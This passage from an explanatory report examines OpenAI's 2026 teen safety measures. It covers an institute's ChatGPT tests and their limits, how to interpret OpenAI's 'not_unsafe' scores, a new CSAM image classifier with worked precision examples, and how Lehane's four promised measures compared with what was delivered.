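It is much less informative about how often real teenagers come to harm. The psychiatrists chose serious prompts, so the 26% of answers that named no resource is a rate for difficult cases, not ordinary chats. A tester who goes through a dozen psychiatric conditions on one account also doesn't behave like most teenagers, and OpenAI's software might treat such an account differently. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the results don't show how well the protections work in Hindi, for example.

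The institute didn't measure whether its scorers agreed with one another. This matters little for checking whether an answer names a hotline, but more for judging whether ChatGPT sounds like a friend. The testers also didn't test image generation, so their results don't show whether a teenager could use ChatGPT to sexualise a classmate's photo.

The institute gets some of its money from makers of products it tests, but its criticism of ChatGPT gives little reason to suspect favouritism. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports the same findings, but Fowler works with the institute, so his article is not independent confirmation.

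Some results may also be out of date. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a post on "new protections for teens" dated 30 October, three weeks after the institute's report.

### OpenAI's scores for users under 18

OpenAI started publishing its own tests of how models treat teenagers in the August system card. The tests use some of the most challenging examples from real ChatGPT traffic, on self-harm, eating disorders, age-restricted goods, graphic violence and sexual content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, also have sections on users under 18. Regular publication lets outsiders check whether a new model is worse than the last one, which they couldn't do when OpenAI had published only principles.

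The August metric, "not_unsafe," is the share of answers that contain nothing disallowed, so a perfect score is 1. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* explains that a grading model checks each answer against the company's policies.

Scores close to 1 can hide large changes in how often a model fails. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model scores 0.98 on sexual content and its successor scores 0.90. Both look high, but subtracting each score from 1 gives the failures:

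- Older model: 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, or 2% of test cases
- Newer model: 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, or 10% of test cases

The newer model would fail five times as often, although its score is only 0.08 lower.

OpenAI generally explains failures in these tests by saying that the cases are deliberately hard and that it runs the model without the additional filters ChatGPT uses. It warns against treating the results as estimates of how often something goes wrong in ordinary use, so even a 10% failure rate would not mean that one in ten teenagers who raised the subject of sex got unsuitable material. But hard cases explain a low score better than they explain a drop from one model to the next. If a newer model scored lower than an older one on the same cases, both without filters, ChatGPT would depend more on its filters to protect teenagers.

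In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 did better than earlier models on sexual content and age-restricted goods, although it found no statistically significant differences between them. In a separate test that used simulated conversations and was not specifically about teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. OpenAI said it had not seen this decline when it tried the model with real users, and that it would investigate the discrepancy.

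These scores are compatible with the institute's findings because the two groups measured different things. OpenAI checks whether an answer contains forbidden content, so a kind refusal to discuss self-harm that never mentions a hotline could pass its test and fail the institute's. The institute also tested the finished product, including its filters and alerts, which is closer to what a teenager would use.

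### The November tools against CSAM

On 16 November, OpenAI turned to protecting children depicted in sexual abuse material. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents the new tools as a continuation of its April Blueprint, which told other companies what they should do but gave them few tools for doing it.

The main tool is a classifier that looks for CSAM in images, including images not in any database of known material. It scores each image to guide human reviewers and estimates whether the image was made by AI. OpenAI developed the classifier with help from NCMEC and offers it free to organisations it has vetted.

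OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images users had uploaded. It estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) attributes this result to tests with partners, but Newsroom America lists the partners' results separately.

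Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 300 of them were abusive. The calculation would be:

| | Old tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| Abusive images among them | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 700 | 220 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 30% | 58% |

The 300 is invented, but the improvement doesn't depend on it. The flags include the same number of abusive images as before, but there are only 52% as many flags, so each is 1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9 times as likely to be right. This is the "about twice" that OpenAI reported.

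If 520 flags from the new classifier include all the abusive images the old tool found with 1,000, then at most about 52% of the old tool's flags were correct. The rest were false alarms, and a person may have had to check each one. With fewer false alarms, reviewers can spend more time on real abuse, and strangers look at fewer innocent family photos. But the new classifier did not find more abuse than the old one, and the comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both missed.

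Three companies reported their own early results:

- **fal**, which hosts image and video models, said reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.
- **invideo AI**, a video generator, said one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- **SafetyKit**, a content-moderation company, said the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

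These percentages aren't comparable, because the first covers only the flags the classifier was most confident about, the second depends on when a company decides to ban someone, and the third is the share of known cases the classifier caught. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for the classifier with sections on its performance across demographic groups and its known limitations, which should help other companies decide how much to trust it.

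ChatGPT already blocked requests for CSAM. Now it also shows a warning that explains the consequences and directs the person to specialist help. OpenAI deletes the conversation and limits the person's ChatGPT access to that help for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to longer suspensions, a permanent ban or a report to the authorities.

The one-day suspension for trying to find sexual images of children is presumably based on the idea that some people can still be stopped after a first attempt, and that a warning with a helpline might do this better than a silent refusal. The suspension may seem lenient, and someone more determined could use another service during those 24 hours. Joel Scanlan, a researcher at the University of Tasmania, evaluated a trial of the messages, but neither Newsroom America nor Technopolis News reports how many people they deterred.

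The classifier could help prevent a scandal like Grok's if companies used it to check their models' output before publishing it. Like the April Blueprint, it would do little for the adult women in Grok's images, and it might miss pictures of children in swimwear.

### Lehane's four measures in December

By December, OpenAI had introduced some version of all four measures Lehane named in Davos, though two of them differed considerably from his description:

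| Measure | What OpenAI had introduced | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Age verification | Age prediction, with verification mainly for adults who appeal | Poorly for teenagers who registered as adults |
| Under-18 models | Teenage settings and extra training for its usual models | Well on sexual roleplay, unevenly in a crisis |
| Parental controls | Controls since September 2025, with additions in 2026 | Partly, and only on linked accounts |
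| Ban on companion-style bots for children | Rules on how ChatGPT talks to teenagers | Well on explicit romance, poorly on friend-like talk |

Age verification differed most from what he had said. ChatGPT never asked the institute's testers to prove their age, even on the adult accounts where they said they were 13. The error rates that newspapers reported in March had already suggested that many minors would get past the age checks.

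The "under-18 models" came closer. OpenAI had no separate model for teenagers, but it had changed how its ordinary models treated them, which is what matters to the user. However, the testers found no difference between how ChatGPT treated a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, who need quite different answers about sex or independence from their parents.

Parental controls were the only measure OpenAI had clearly delivered as Lehane described it. Quiet Hours, the times when a parent makes ChatGPT unavailable, worked unless the teenager changed the device's time zone. The alerts, which matter more, were much less dependable.

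ChatGPT still acted as a companion to children, though OpenAI had stopped the most obvious form of this, romance. When a tester said they might have a crush on it, ChatGPT turned down the romance but offered to "keep chatting in a friendly way."
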